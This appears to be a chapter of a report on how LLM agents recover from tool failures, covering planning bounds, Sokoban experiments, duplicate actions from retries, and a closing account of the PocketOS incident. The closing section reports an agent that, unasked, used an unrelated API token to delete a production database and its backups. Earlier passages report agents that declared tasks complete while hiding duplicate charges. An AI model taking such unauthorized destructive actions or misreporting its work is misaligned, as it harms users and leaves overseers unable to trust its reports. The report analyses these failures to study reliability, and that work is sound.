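### The Verify-Backtrack Loop

Sometimes an agent keeps failing because it has missed a precondition. FF can read an action's preconditions from the formal problem, but a language model has to infer them. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a procedure to ReAct for handling missed preconditions. The program keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current subgoal at the top. It prompts the model to check whether the current subgoal still serves the task and whether the agent can attempt it yet. This check happens when the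 subgoal is new, after a failed action, and after a significant change in the environment.

If Ana's agent is trying to book a room but hasn't logged in, the program adds "log in" to the top of the stack. Once the agent logs in, the program removes that subgoal and the agent returns to the booking. After two failures in a row on the same subgoal, the model has to choose a diagnosis. If it chooses a missing precondition, the program adds a new subgoal. If it chooses a temporary fault, the agent retries, and if it chooses a bad plan, the agent returns to the goal below on the stack.

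The table shows success rates with ReAct and then with the new procedure. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps, and in ScienceWorld, they carry out simple experiments in a text game.

| Model | AppWorld, harder tasks | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9% → 31% | 81% → 87% | 33% → 47% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 32% | 85% → 95% | 51% → 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% → 60% | 84% → 95% | 58% → 72% |

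The gain on AppWorld was large only for Qwen, the smallest model. GPT-4o solved six more of the 417 harder tasks and two more of the 168 ordinary ones. Both methods were allowed the same number of actions, but the new procedure used more tokens. For Qwen on the harder AppWorld tasks, it doubled average tokens per run but reduced tokens per solved task by 44%. On ScienceWorld, tokens per solved task rose by 71%.

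The stack did not help without good decisions about how to change it. When Liu and colleagues removed the diagnosis step, GPT-4o's success rate on the ordinary AppWorld tasks fell to 39%, below ReAct's 49%. These decisions still depend on the model's judgment, so the procedure can add the wrong subgoal or abandon a good one.

Returning to an earlier goal also doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. In one AppWorld task, an agent using a different reflection method was supposed to request $13 from someone named Stacy but sent Stacy the money instead. If an agent using the new procedure made the same mistake, changing its stack would not bring the money back.

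### Results on newer models

Newer models recover reliably from some simple failures. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on reading files, creating an issue and writing a report in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The faults included calls that never reached the server and temporary limits on the number of requests. In the later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model received no advice on recovery and completed every recoverable case that had a result, although the program around them handled some of the recovery automatically.

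Recovery advice had mixed effects. In Gupta's main experiment, GPT-4o mini completed 66% of runs after a neutral reminder and 57% after a list of unfinished steps with recovery advice. In all 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, the agent had hit a temporary request limit, and after the advice it made no further calls even though its tools were still available. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked, which may have encouraged the agent to stop. In an earlier experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol also failed after the advice in 17 cases where it succeeded after the neutral reminder, all during bursts of server errors. A revised version of the advice that also listed the calls that had gone through raised the number of runs in which GPT-4o mini produced the correct files and issues from 72 to 82 out of 96.

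*Bench2Robust* (2026) tested seven models on a wider range of tasks, divided into ten sets. Tool failures lowered scores in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. Gupta's tasks are easier in one important respect, because the prompt supplies the exact text of the issue and the report. They test whether an agent can complete a known procedure despite interruptions, whereas *Hell or High Water* requires the agent to find a different procedure.

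## Agents in tasks where one wrong step is fatal

In Sokoban, a player must push every box onto a marked goal square. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box against a wall can only slide along it. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses the term "trap states" for positions from which the puzzle can't be solved. *PACE* (2026) contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can reverse any mistake.

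*TAPE* (Jeong, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies ReAct agents in Sokoban, where a wrong step can rule out success. It also limits the number of moves, so even an otherwise harmless mistake could be fatal.

### Viable actions and two kinds of error

An action is viable if the agent still has some chance of reaching the goal after taking it. Formally, action a is viable in state s if there is a number of steps K, at least 1, for which

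Pr(the goal holds K steps after s, given that the agent takes a) > 0

If the task has a budget, the agent must also reach the goal within it.

Jeong and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can take an action that is not viable. In a planning error, the model decides on such an action while reasoning, for example pushing a box into a corner. In a sampling error, the model outputs a different action from the one it planned. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can reason that it should go left and then output "right". A sampling error is fatal only if the substituted action is not viable.

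This definition counts an action as viable if it has any chance of success. In the climber problem, that includes climbing down without the ladder, so all-outcomes FF-Replan makes no planning error when it chooses that route, even though the climber dies 40% of the time. The difference between possible and likely success doesn't matter in Sokoban, where every move has a predictable result, but it would matter on a booking site.

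### A bound on ReAct's success

If a task needs at least T actions, Jeong and colleagues show that a ReAct agent's probability of success is at most

[(1 − εₚ)(1 − εₛδ_b) + εₚεₛδᵣ]ᵀ

The expression in square brackets is the probability that one action is viable:

- εₚ is the planning error rate, so 1 − εₚ is the chance that the planned action is viable.
- εₛ is the sampling error rate, and δ_b is the share of sampling errors that turn a viable plan into a fatal action. A good plan therefore survives execution with probability 1 − εₛδ_b.
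- δᵣ is the share of sampling errors that turn a fatal plan into a viable action. The product εₚεₛδᵣ is the chance of such a lucky correction.

The exponent is T because every action has to be viable. The bound assumes that error rates stay the same throughout the task and that errors at different steps are independent.

Suppose an agent has a 2% planning error and a 5% sampling error, 30% of its sampling errors are fatal, and there are no lucky corrections. Each action is then viable with probability 0.98 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.3) = 0.9653. The bound is 0.9653²⁰, or about 0.49, for a 20-step task and about 0.17 for a 50-step task.

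Planning errors do more damage here than sampling errors, even though they are less common, because all of them are fatal. Eliminating planning errors would raise the 20-step bound to 0.74, compared with 0.67 for eliminating sampling errors.

### How a budget creates dead ends

Harmless failures don't lower the chance of success under the earlier formula p/(p + d), but they do when the agent has a limited budget, because each retry uses some of it.

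Suppose Ana's agent has to make two bookings, each request succeeds 80% of the time, and a failed request changes nothing on the booking site. The agent makes both bookings 97% of the time if it is limited to four requests, 90% if it is limited to three, and 64% if it is limited to two. If the limit is three and the first two requests fail, the agent has reached a dead end even though the failures did no damage on the site, because it has only one request left for two bookings.

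Jeong and colleagues' Sokoban puzzles have tight move limits. The easier puzzles need six moves and allow eight, while the harder ones need ten and allow twelve. Walking into a wall wastes one move, and a step in the wrong direction usually wastes two because the player has to come back.

In a run published by Jeong and colleagues, a ReAct agent reaches the square below the box in four moves. It has four moves left and needs only to push upward twice, but it steps down instead. Jeong and colleagues mark this step as the mistake, but it is viable by their definition because three moves remain and three are enough. The next move, into the bottom wall, is the fatal one. The agent then walks into the same wall twice more. On the same puzzle, an agent using their method, TAPE, makes a detour of the same length but reaches the goal on its eighth and last move.

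Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, prove that every failed run has exactly one fatal step, at which the task goes from solvable to unsolvable, provided that the task was solvable at the start, actions have predictable results and there is a step limit. The task cannot become solvable again, because if an agent can succeed after a step, it could also have succeeded before it by taking that step. The limit is necessary because an agent with unlimited steps could wander forever without making success impossible. The result holds only approximately on live websites, where refreshing a page might restore a lost option.

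In the researchers' own experiments, web agents had 30 steps. Without further training, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, got stuck in a loop in about 97% of its runs, so most of its failures seem to have come from running out of steps rather than from a single disastrous click.

A generous limit on errors can also hide how often an agent makes mistakes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined quantized models, which store their numbers with less precision to save memory. The lower precision caused extra failures, but the agents recovered from them until the limit was tightened. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that recovery itself uses resources, and a failed attempt still takes time and money.

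*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) combines a budget with the risk that a failed attempt makes the next one worse. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, each later one succeeds with probability p₁, and the budget allows K attempts, the probability of success is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

With 12 tool calls and four calls per attempt, the agent gets three attempts (K = 3). If the first attempt has a 50% chance of success (p₀) and the record of a failure lowers the chance for each later attempt to 30%, the agent succeeds 75.5% of the time. Without that effect, it would succeed 87.5% of the time.

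### How TAPE works

TAPE tries to reduce both kinds of error while keeping the ability to replan:

1. The language model writes several complete plans. The program joins them into a graph, merging states that are the same in every way that matters, so a route can begin with one plan and finish with another.
2. The model estimates the cost of each action and the value of each final state. A conventional optimization program then picks the best route that fits the remaining budget.
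3. The program blocks every output except the chosen action, which prevents sampling errors.
4. The program compares the new state with the predicted one. If they match, the agent takes the next action on the route. Otherwise, it returns to the first step and makes new plans.

The last step resembles FF-Replan's rule of replanning only after an unexpected result. But FF works from a formal description of the problem, whereas TAPE's optimizer depends on the language model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a push will work, the optimizer may choose a route that relies on that push.

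Jeong and colleagues calculate that having d different actions to choose from reduces the planning error from εₚ to εₚᵈ. Two candidates would cut a 2% error rate to 0.04%. This assumes that the candidates fail independently and that the optimizer picks a viable action whenever there is one. Both assumptions are optimistic, because the same model writes all the plans and supplies the estimates used to compare them. More plans don't always help. Success was highest with four and lower with eight, perhaps because the model merged so many less consistently.

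### Results in Sokoban

The main comparison used GPT-4.1 mini on the easier puzzles. It included Plan-and-Act, in which the model writes a full plan first and keeps it in the prompt while it acts.

| Method | Success | Reported planning error | Reported sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5% | 50.7% | 8.3% |
| Plan-and-Act | 17% | 47.7% | 4.7% |
| TAPE | 46% | 36.7% | 0% |

Each success rate comes from ten runs on each of ten maps. The reported standard errors are five points or less, but with so few maps, results on other puzzles could differ by more than that. TAPE also beat versions of ReAct and Plan-and-Act that sampled as many plans at each step, so generating more plans does not fully explain its advantage.

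Jeong and colleagues also removed parts of TAPE to measure what each contributed.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full TAPE | 46% |
| Without the optimizer | 42% |
| Without replanning | 38% |
| Without forced actions | 36% |
| Replanning only | 37% |
| Optimizer only | 30% |
| Forced actions only | 19% |
| None of the three | 11% |

Removing replanning from the full system lowered success by eight percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Adding replanning to the version with none of the three parts raised success from 11% to 37%, a larger gain than either of the other parts produced alone. This second result is stronger evidence that replanning helps.

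Replanning helps even in a game without random outcomes because the agent itself makes mistakes. It may misjudge where a wall is or output the wrong move, and if it has a spare move, it can still correct the error. When Jeong and colleagues raised the move limit from 8 to as many as 22, TAPE's success rose from 46% to 75%. More than half of its failures at 8 moves therefore seem to have come from the tight limit and not from trapped boxes, which extra moves could not free.

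Budgets had a similar effect in other tasks. In a set of arithmetic problems, the agent could choose between fast tools that often failed and slower, more reliable ones, and the harder version allowed less time. Across all four types of task, going from the easy to the hard version reduced ReAct's success by an average of 55.4% and TAPE's by 27.7%.

### Testing the bound against the data

Jeong and colleagues don't report how many sampling errors were fatal or lucky, but the reported error rates are enough to calculate the bound for the best and worst cases. With T = 6, the maximum success rate is 0.9% to 2.3% for ReAct, 1.5% to 2.6% for Plan-and-Act and 6.4% for TAPE. Each method exceeded its supposed maximum. ReAct's 5% could be luck, but TAPE's 46% is about seven times its bound.

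The likely explanation is how Jeong and colleagues estimated the errors. They averaged over every step, including those after a run reached a dead end. No action is viable after that point, so a single fatal mistake adds a planning error at every remaining step. In the run where the agent walked into the wall, the last three of the eight moves would count as errors, even though only the first of those three was fatal. The bound requires the error rate among choices made while the goal was still reachable.

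A rough correction is possible if we assume that failed runs used all eight moves and successful ones used six. TAPE's 100 runs would then contain 46 × 6 + 54 × 8 = 708 moves. At an error rate of 36.7%, about 260 of these would be errors, or 4.8 per failed run. Only the first error in each failed run made success impossible. Excluding the other 206 or so leaves about 502 moves that the agent chose while it could still succeed. Of these, 54 were fatal, a rate of about 11% instead of 37%.

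| Method | Measured success | Bound from reported errors | Corrected error rate | Bound from corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5% | 0.9–2.3% | 20% | 27% |
| Plan-and-Act | 17% | 1.5–2.6% | 17% | 32% |
| TAPE | 46% | 6.4% | 11% | 51% |

The corrected bounds ignore sampling errors, but all three are now above the measured success rates, as they should be. The gap is widest for ReAct, perhaps because an agent that wastes moves must make more than six choices, any of which could be fatal. The error rate is also unlikely to be constant, because the two spare moves make most early slips harmless, but any slip after they are used up ends the attempt.

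Differences between maps could have contributed to the original mismatch. If the planning error were 2% on half of the maps and 72% on the other half, the average would be 37%, but the agent would succeed about 44% of the time because it would solve most of the maps with the lower error.

### Stronger models and newer tests

Jeong and colleagues repeated the Sokoban test with four other models. The ReAct figures below are calculated from the relative gains they report.

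| Model | ReAct | TAPE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano | 66% | 98% |

These figures conflict with their statement that ReAct's success rises steadily across the five models, from 22% to 66%. They also say that weaker models benefit more from TAPE, but the weakest gained 12 percentage points and the strongest gained 32.

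TAPE with GPT-5 nano solved almost all of the six-move puzzles, so harder ones are needed to show where newer models fail. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on simplified Sokoban puzzles. Performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves, and giving the models formal planning tools helped only modestly.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trains a model to generate future states before committing to a plan. Its "Deadlock" test set includes puzzles with three and four boxes. In the published examples, the model failed early in training but later solved both sizes, though it took longer to learn the four-box puzzle. These are selected puzzles, so they don't show how often the method works.

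In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on Sokoban with a limit of 2,500 tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56.2% of the puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 39.1%, GPT-5.2 Instant 35.2% and Qwen3 235B 7.0%. These results aren't comparable with TAPE's, because a model could fail by reasoning too long even if every move was sound.

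Lin and colleagues also replayed each run, in Sokoban and three other environments, and asked the model after every turn whether it could still finish. In failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, since a better agent might have succeeded from the same position. But the predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. Ending a run as soon as the model predicted failure would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

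Agents often have evidence of a mistake well before a run ends. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them answering research questions. The error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

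## Repeating a tool call that may already have worked

A timeout on a booking request from Ana's agent doesn't show whether the airline never received the request or sold the seat and sent a reply that was lost. If the agent sends the request again, it may buy a second €240 seat. That would leave €120 of Ana's €600, too little for the €300 room. If neither seat is refundable, the retry has created a dead end.

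### Lost requests and lost replies

Distributed systems, in which programs on different machines communicate over a network, have always had this problem. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, explains that it is fairly easy to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by sending requests until one is confirmed. The first approach may leave the action undone, and the second may repeat it. Performing an action exactly once is harder, so some software uses at-least-once execution instead. For example, one AWS toolkit for multi-step workflows reruns any interrupted step by default, so the code in each step has to be safe to run twice.

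The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique value that the client creates for each intended action and sends with the first request and every retry. The service saves its result under the key and, if the key arrives again, returns that result instead of repeating the action. Amazon Pay stores keys indefinitely and returns an error if a client reuses one with different request values. Agents increasingly need this protection because they can now pay for online services through protocols such as x402. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported total of more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period and describes idempotency mechanisms in two rival protocols.

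An agent that retries a tool call without an idempotency key relies on the assumption that the first call had no effect. FF-Replan's plans also rely on assumed outcomes, but for actions it has not yet taken, and it always observed the true state after a wrong assumption. The agent may never detect its error, because the second call returns the ordinary confirmation it expected and so nothing prompts it to replan.

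Checking whether a call worked before retrying it reduces the risk of duplicating the action. Suppose that in 50 of every 100 timeouts the request never arrived, in 40 it succeeded but the reply was lost, and in 10 it is still on its way and will succeed later. An agent that always retries creates 50 duplicates, while one that checks first and retries only if it finds nothing creates 10. The second agent retries 60 times, so one in six of its retries still duplicates the action.

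### Twelve faults and nine models

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often current models make this mistake. The agents did simulated office work, such as billing customers or announcing a software release, with tools for social media, payments, tickets, email, databases and software deployment. Each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. A program introduced a fault at a chosen request and recorded every effect in a ledger that the agent could not see. A charge that an agent made twice and then refunded still counted as a duplicate. The study covered 25,930 runs and used these twelve faults:

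| What the agent receives | What happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing | Check, then retry |
| Timeout | The action worked but the reply went missing | Check, then move on |
| Timeout | The action takes effect 90 seconds after the request | Retry with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout | The action takes effect after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Retry with the same key |
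| Server error (HTTP 500) | Nothing | Check, then retry |
| Server error (HTTP 500) | The action worked | Check, then move on |
| Timeout on a batch | The first half worked | Check, then send the missing items |
| Success | The network delivered the request twice, and both copies worked | Send a key with the first request |
| One of four clear errors, such as a rate limit | Nothing | Follow the error message |

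The agents could not tell a failed request from a successful one whose reply was missing. In matched pairs of these cases, an agent took the same first action after the timeout 87% of the time, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical case. Clear errors led to duplicates in only 0.4% of runs.

The next table shows how often each model duplicated an action. The first results column combines the faults that an immediate check can resolve (a missing reply, a misleading server error and a half-finished batch).

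| Model | Faults a check can resolve | Action takes effect 90 seconds late | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
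| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned runs, so its figures are less comparable. The other models' rates in the last column are almost identical because the agent receives a normal success message and has no decision to make. Only a key on the original request can prevent the duplicate, so these rates mostly reflect how many of the tools accept a key.

The first six models in the table almost always handled a missing reply correctly, duplicating the action in 0.5% of those runs. They duplicated it in 8% of runs with a misleading server error and in 56% of runs where the action was late.

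Agents repeated fewer actions when they were instructed to act exactly once. In a test of six models, removing that instruction raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve and from 58% to 71% for late actions. Someone asking an agent to send an invoice is unlikely to add "exactly once", so the main results may understate the problem.

The agents rarely reported what had gone wrong. In 90% of the 1,279 main-test runs with a duplicate, the agent declared the task completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, so Ana would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

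### A LinkedIn post that appeared twice

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn and Weibo, open a ticket and send an email. Its first LinkedIn request was one of those that take effect late. Leaving out the Weibo post, the run went as follows:

1. The agent sent the LinkedIn post, and the request timed out.
2. It listed the recent LinkedIn posts. The announcement was not there, because the service had not yet published it.
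3. It sent the post again and received a confirmation.
4. It listed the posts once more, opened the ticket, sent the email and reported the task as completed.
5. The original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, so the announcement appeared twice.

The list of LinkedIn posts was accurate and up to date. It showed that the post did not exist yet, but the agent needed to know whether the first request could still create it.

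An idempotency key would have solved this without a check, but the simulated LinkedIn tool ignored keys. If it had supported them and both requests had carried the same key, the service would have published the post when the retry arrived, saved the result, and published nothing when it processed the delayed original. The key has to be on the first request, because a service cannot match a retry to an original that had no key. The Mastodon tool accepted keys. In another run, Opus published a post there, received a timeout and immediately retried without checking, and the key prevented a duplicate.

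GPT-6 Astra faced the same LinkedIn fault. It asked the on-call operator for help instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once. Asking for help might work less well in practice than in the simulation, where the operator always answers truthfully after 15 minutes, long after the 90-second delay has passed. A colleague who looked immediately could see the same empty list as the agent.

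Li proves that no way of checking can solve the problem in general. Suppose that a tool does not accept keys, and that an agent always finishes the task within time T if its original request never arrives. The agent must then send a second request by time T. Now suppose that the original request does arrive, but its effect becomes visible only after T. Until then, the agent cannot distinguish this case from the first, so it again sends a second request, and both take effect. The agent can avoid this only by sometimes leaving the task unfinished or by knowing the longest possible delay.

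Waiting works well if the longest delay is short and known. With the fixed 90-second delay, four models acting normally avoided both duplicates and omissions in 39% of runs. A program that made them wait two minutes before checking raised this to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, the rate was only 84% with an hour's wait, and the average run took 50 minutes. When all the tools accepted keys, the agents reached 92% in less than a minute.

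All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then repeated a late request created a duplicate. This doesn't show that waiting is useless, because the group leaves out the cases where waiting helped. An agent that waited and found its post on the list had no reason to repeat the request.

### Models, surrounding software and tool design

Whether a better model helps depends on the fault. Li estimated how much each factor contributed to the explained variation in duplicates, separately for faults that an immediate check can resolve and for late and double-delivered requests.

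| Factor | A check can resolve the fault | A check cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool design | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

Li added this division after planning the study. The planned analysis combined all the faults and attributed only 9% to the model. The shares also depend on which models are compared. With only strong models, the model's share for faults that a check can resolve fell from 53% to 39%.

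That second comparison also varied the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. Three commercial or open harnesses and a minimal agent loop produced duplicates at rates between 26% and 30%, and the harness accounted for at most 3% of the explained variation.

Software around the model can still duplicate actions if it retries without telling the model. When Li added a layer that automatically resent failed requests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. If an action worked but its reply was lost, the layer repeated the action before the model saw an error. The Ruby library described in Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* also retries automatically, but it attaches an idempotency key so that the server can recognize a repeated request.

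Changing the tools had the largest effect. Li added an optional key to every tool that could create a duplicate, and agents used it in 98% of runs with a fault. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For late actions it fell from 61% to 9%, and for requests delivered twice from 74% to 7%. In this test and the one on waiting, agents reused the original key in 432 retries of late requests, and none of these caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from retries that didn't reuse an original key. In 56 of these, the first request had no key, and 68% of the 56 duplicated the action. In the other two, the agent changed the key.

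Some attempts to make checking easier led to more duplicate actions. The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions that they could check but that accepted no key, compared with 13% of those they could not check. When they could not check, they usually asked the operator. Li also tested a safety layer and told agents that it would check before any retry. With the layer, GPT-6 Sol's requests for help with late requests fell from 12% of runs to 3%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The layer's check could not detect pending requests either.

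### A wrapper that checks before retrying

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) puts the check in a program around the tools. When the result of a call is unclear, the program waits briefly, then looks for the intended effect. It reports success if it finds the effect, resends the request with the same key if it confirms the effect is missing, and does not resend if it cannot tell. The check has to cover the whole effect, because an invoice record, for example, may exist but lack its amount.

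The experiment used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. Faults included timeouts, delayed visibility, partial updates and conflicts with other changes. At the highest fault level, the probability of a timeout was 35%. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for a total of 300.

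| Task and fault level | Duplicates, retrying without a check | Duplicates, with the wrapper | Task success, without and with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% → 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% → 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% → 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% → 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% → 100% |

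The wrapper reduced duplicates in every case, although the two smallest reductions, for the customer task at low and medium fault levels, could be due to chance. Task success is a less useful measure here because some duplicates evidently did not count against it. The customer task requires exactly one message, yet the wrapper had a 100% success rate even though 20% of runs produced duplicates.

The comparison also gives the wrapper an advantage, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking. Many current models check on their own. Li tested a similar wrapper and found that the share of exactly-once runs stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose only from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, a weaker model.

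In a separate test of the customer task, a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the agent that retried without checking. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that checking matters more than retrying, but the test may not be a fair trial of retries, because the faults may rarely have stopped an action from happening, leaving little for a retry to fix. For each version, the success and duplicate rates add up to about 100%, which suggests that almost every failure was a duplicate.

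The program computes the key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time interval. Retries within a single call share a key, but if the model itself repeats the call later, the key could change with the interval, and the service would then treat the call as a separate request.

### What agent frameworks guarantee

Developers usually build agents on a framework, which supplies the loop, the tool connections and often a way to resume after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 major frameworks and found that none enforced exactly-once execution of tool calls. It lists at least 45 reported problems with the side effects of tool calls. LangGraph could run a tool again when an agent resumed from a saved point, CrewAI resent emails, and retries in n8n repeated charges. Rewinding an agent in Google's Agent Development Kit does not undo the agent's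 effects on other systems, according to the kit's documentation.

These counts of reports are weak evidence of how often the problems occur, and not every report concerns a duplicate. A framework also could not guarantee exactly-once execution alone. Li tested an idealized program that had access to every pending request and blocked any unnecessary retry. It still achieved exactly-once execution in only 87% of runs with a fault, mainly because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice to a tool that did not accept keys.

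### When a retry is safe

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) consider a retry after a timeout justified if a valid key protects it, or if the agent can rule out both that the original request has already worked and that it could still work later. The table applies this rule to three situations that look the same to the agent after a check has found nothing, and shows how many times the action happens in each.

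| Agent's choice | Original failed for good | Original still running | Original worked, but the check was out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry without it | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A read-only call needs no such protection. Ana's agent can safely repeat a fare search because searching changes nothing, although each request uses some of the agent's budget.

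An idempotent call, such as setting a ticket's status to "closed", is also safe to repeat if nothing else is changing the same thing. Repeating it back to back has no further effect, but a delayed request can undo a change made in between. Suppose the agent tells Ana's hotel that she will arrive at 6 p.m., the request times out, and a retry succeeds. Her flight then changes, and the agent updates the time to 9 p.m. If the original request now takes effect, the hotel will expect her at 6 again.

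The same researcher's later study, *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026), produced this kind of error with real tools. One was a file-writing tool whose description marks it as idempotent. The original request emptied the file and then stalled. A retry wrote "AO", and a newer request replaced that with "B-EXPANDED". When the original request resumed, it wrote "AO" over the first two characters, leaving "AOEXPANDED". Without a safeguard, the file ended up wrong in six of nine runs. Waiting for the original request to finish before making the newer change prevented the error.

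For other calls that change something, reusing the same key makes a retry safe if the service enforces the key and has not yet deleted it. Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, simulated refunds on two systems that resume interrupted work. Reusing the key still led to too many refunds in 9 of 42 cases on each system, because the payment service either did not use the key or had deleted it.

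Software can also break the protection by changing the key between retries. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a storage system called Bodega in which the client gives every retry a new identifier. One client writes the value 1, but the reply is late. A second client reads the 1 and replaces it with 2, and then the first client's retry changes it back to 1.

Having software track the key is safer than leaving this to the model. In *RetryBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna had to choose between the original key and an irrelevant one. It recovered safely in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the irrelevant key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. AWS advises agent developers to look up the key in a store of earlier results before acting, and to return the saved result if there is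 one.

Without a key, an empty list of bookings is not enough for the agent to retry safely, because the first request may still take effect. The airline could provide a status page that distinguishes a failed request from a pending one, or it could promise that no request will take effect after, say, two minutes. With that promise, the agent would have to wait two minutes, plus any delay before new bookings appear, and check again. Marla and Bhatnagar also tested a cautious method in which the agent looked for evidence of the earlier refund and never sent the request again. It caused no extra refunds in any of the 42 cases on each system, but it left six unresolved. If Ana's airline offers neither a key nor a reliable check, her agent should stop and tell her that she may already have a seat.

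## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on another task, and the deletion may not have stopped it from finishing that task.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the database's host, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

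### What the agent did

Crane describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and settled on deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage, as the fix. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes requests to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
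4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS's customers were using. The backups stored with it disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

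Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token and that the deletion was immediate. It is less certain whether the agent found the token before or after it formed its plan. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines the incident as an insurance loss, describes an agent that searched the code for a way forward and came across the token. In that account, finding the token may have suggested the plan. Crane's post doesn't include the agent's log, so readers can't check the order.

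### Conflicting reports

Reports differ on what the agent was meant to do. According to Cape Argus (2026), PocketOS used it to help book cars for customers. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says it was performing "system support tasks" while Crane monitored it. Crane, who gave the only first-hand account, mentions neither. PocketOS's own software is for booking cars, which may explain the confusion.

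Sources disagree more about whether the data was permanently lost. Coverage describing a lasting loss includes The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, an article by Techzine, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane later posted better news.

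| Account | What happened to the data |
|---|---|
| Crane, April 25 | Three-month-old backup restored, with significant gaps |
| The Indian Express | Partial backup restored, with significant gaps |
| OECD, April 27 | Significant data loss |
| Techzine | Data from recent months not fully recovered |
| Crane on April 27, quoted by Tom's Hardware | Railway has recovered the data |
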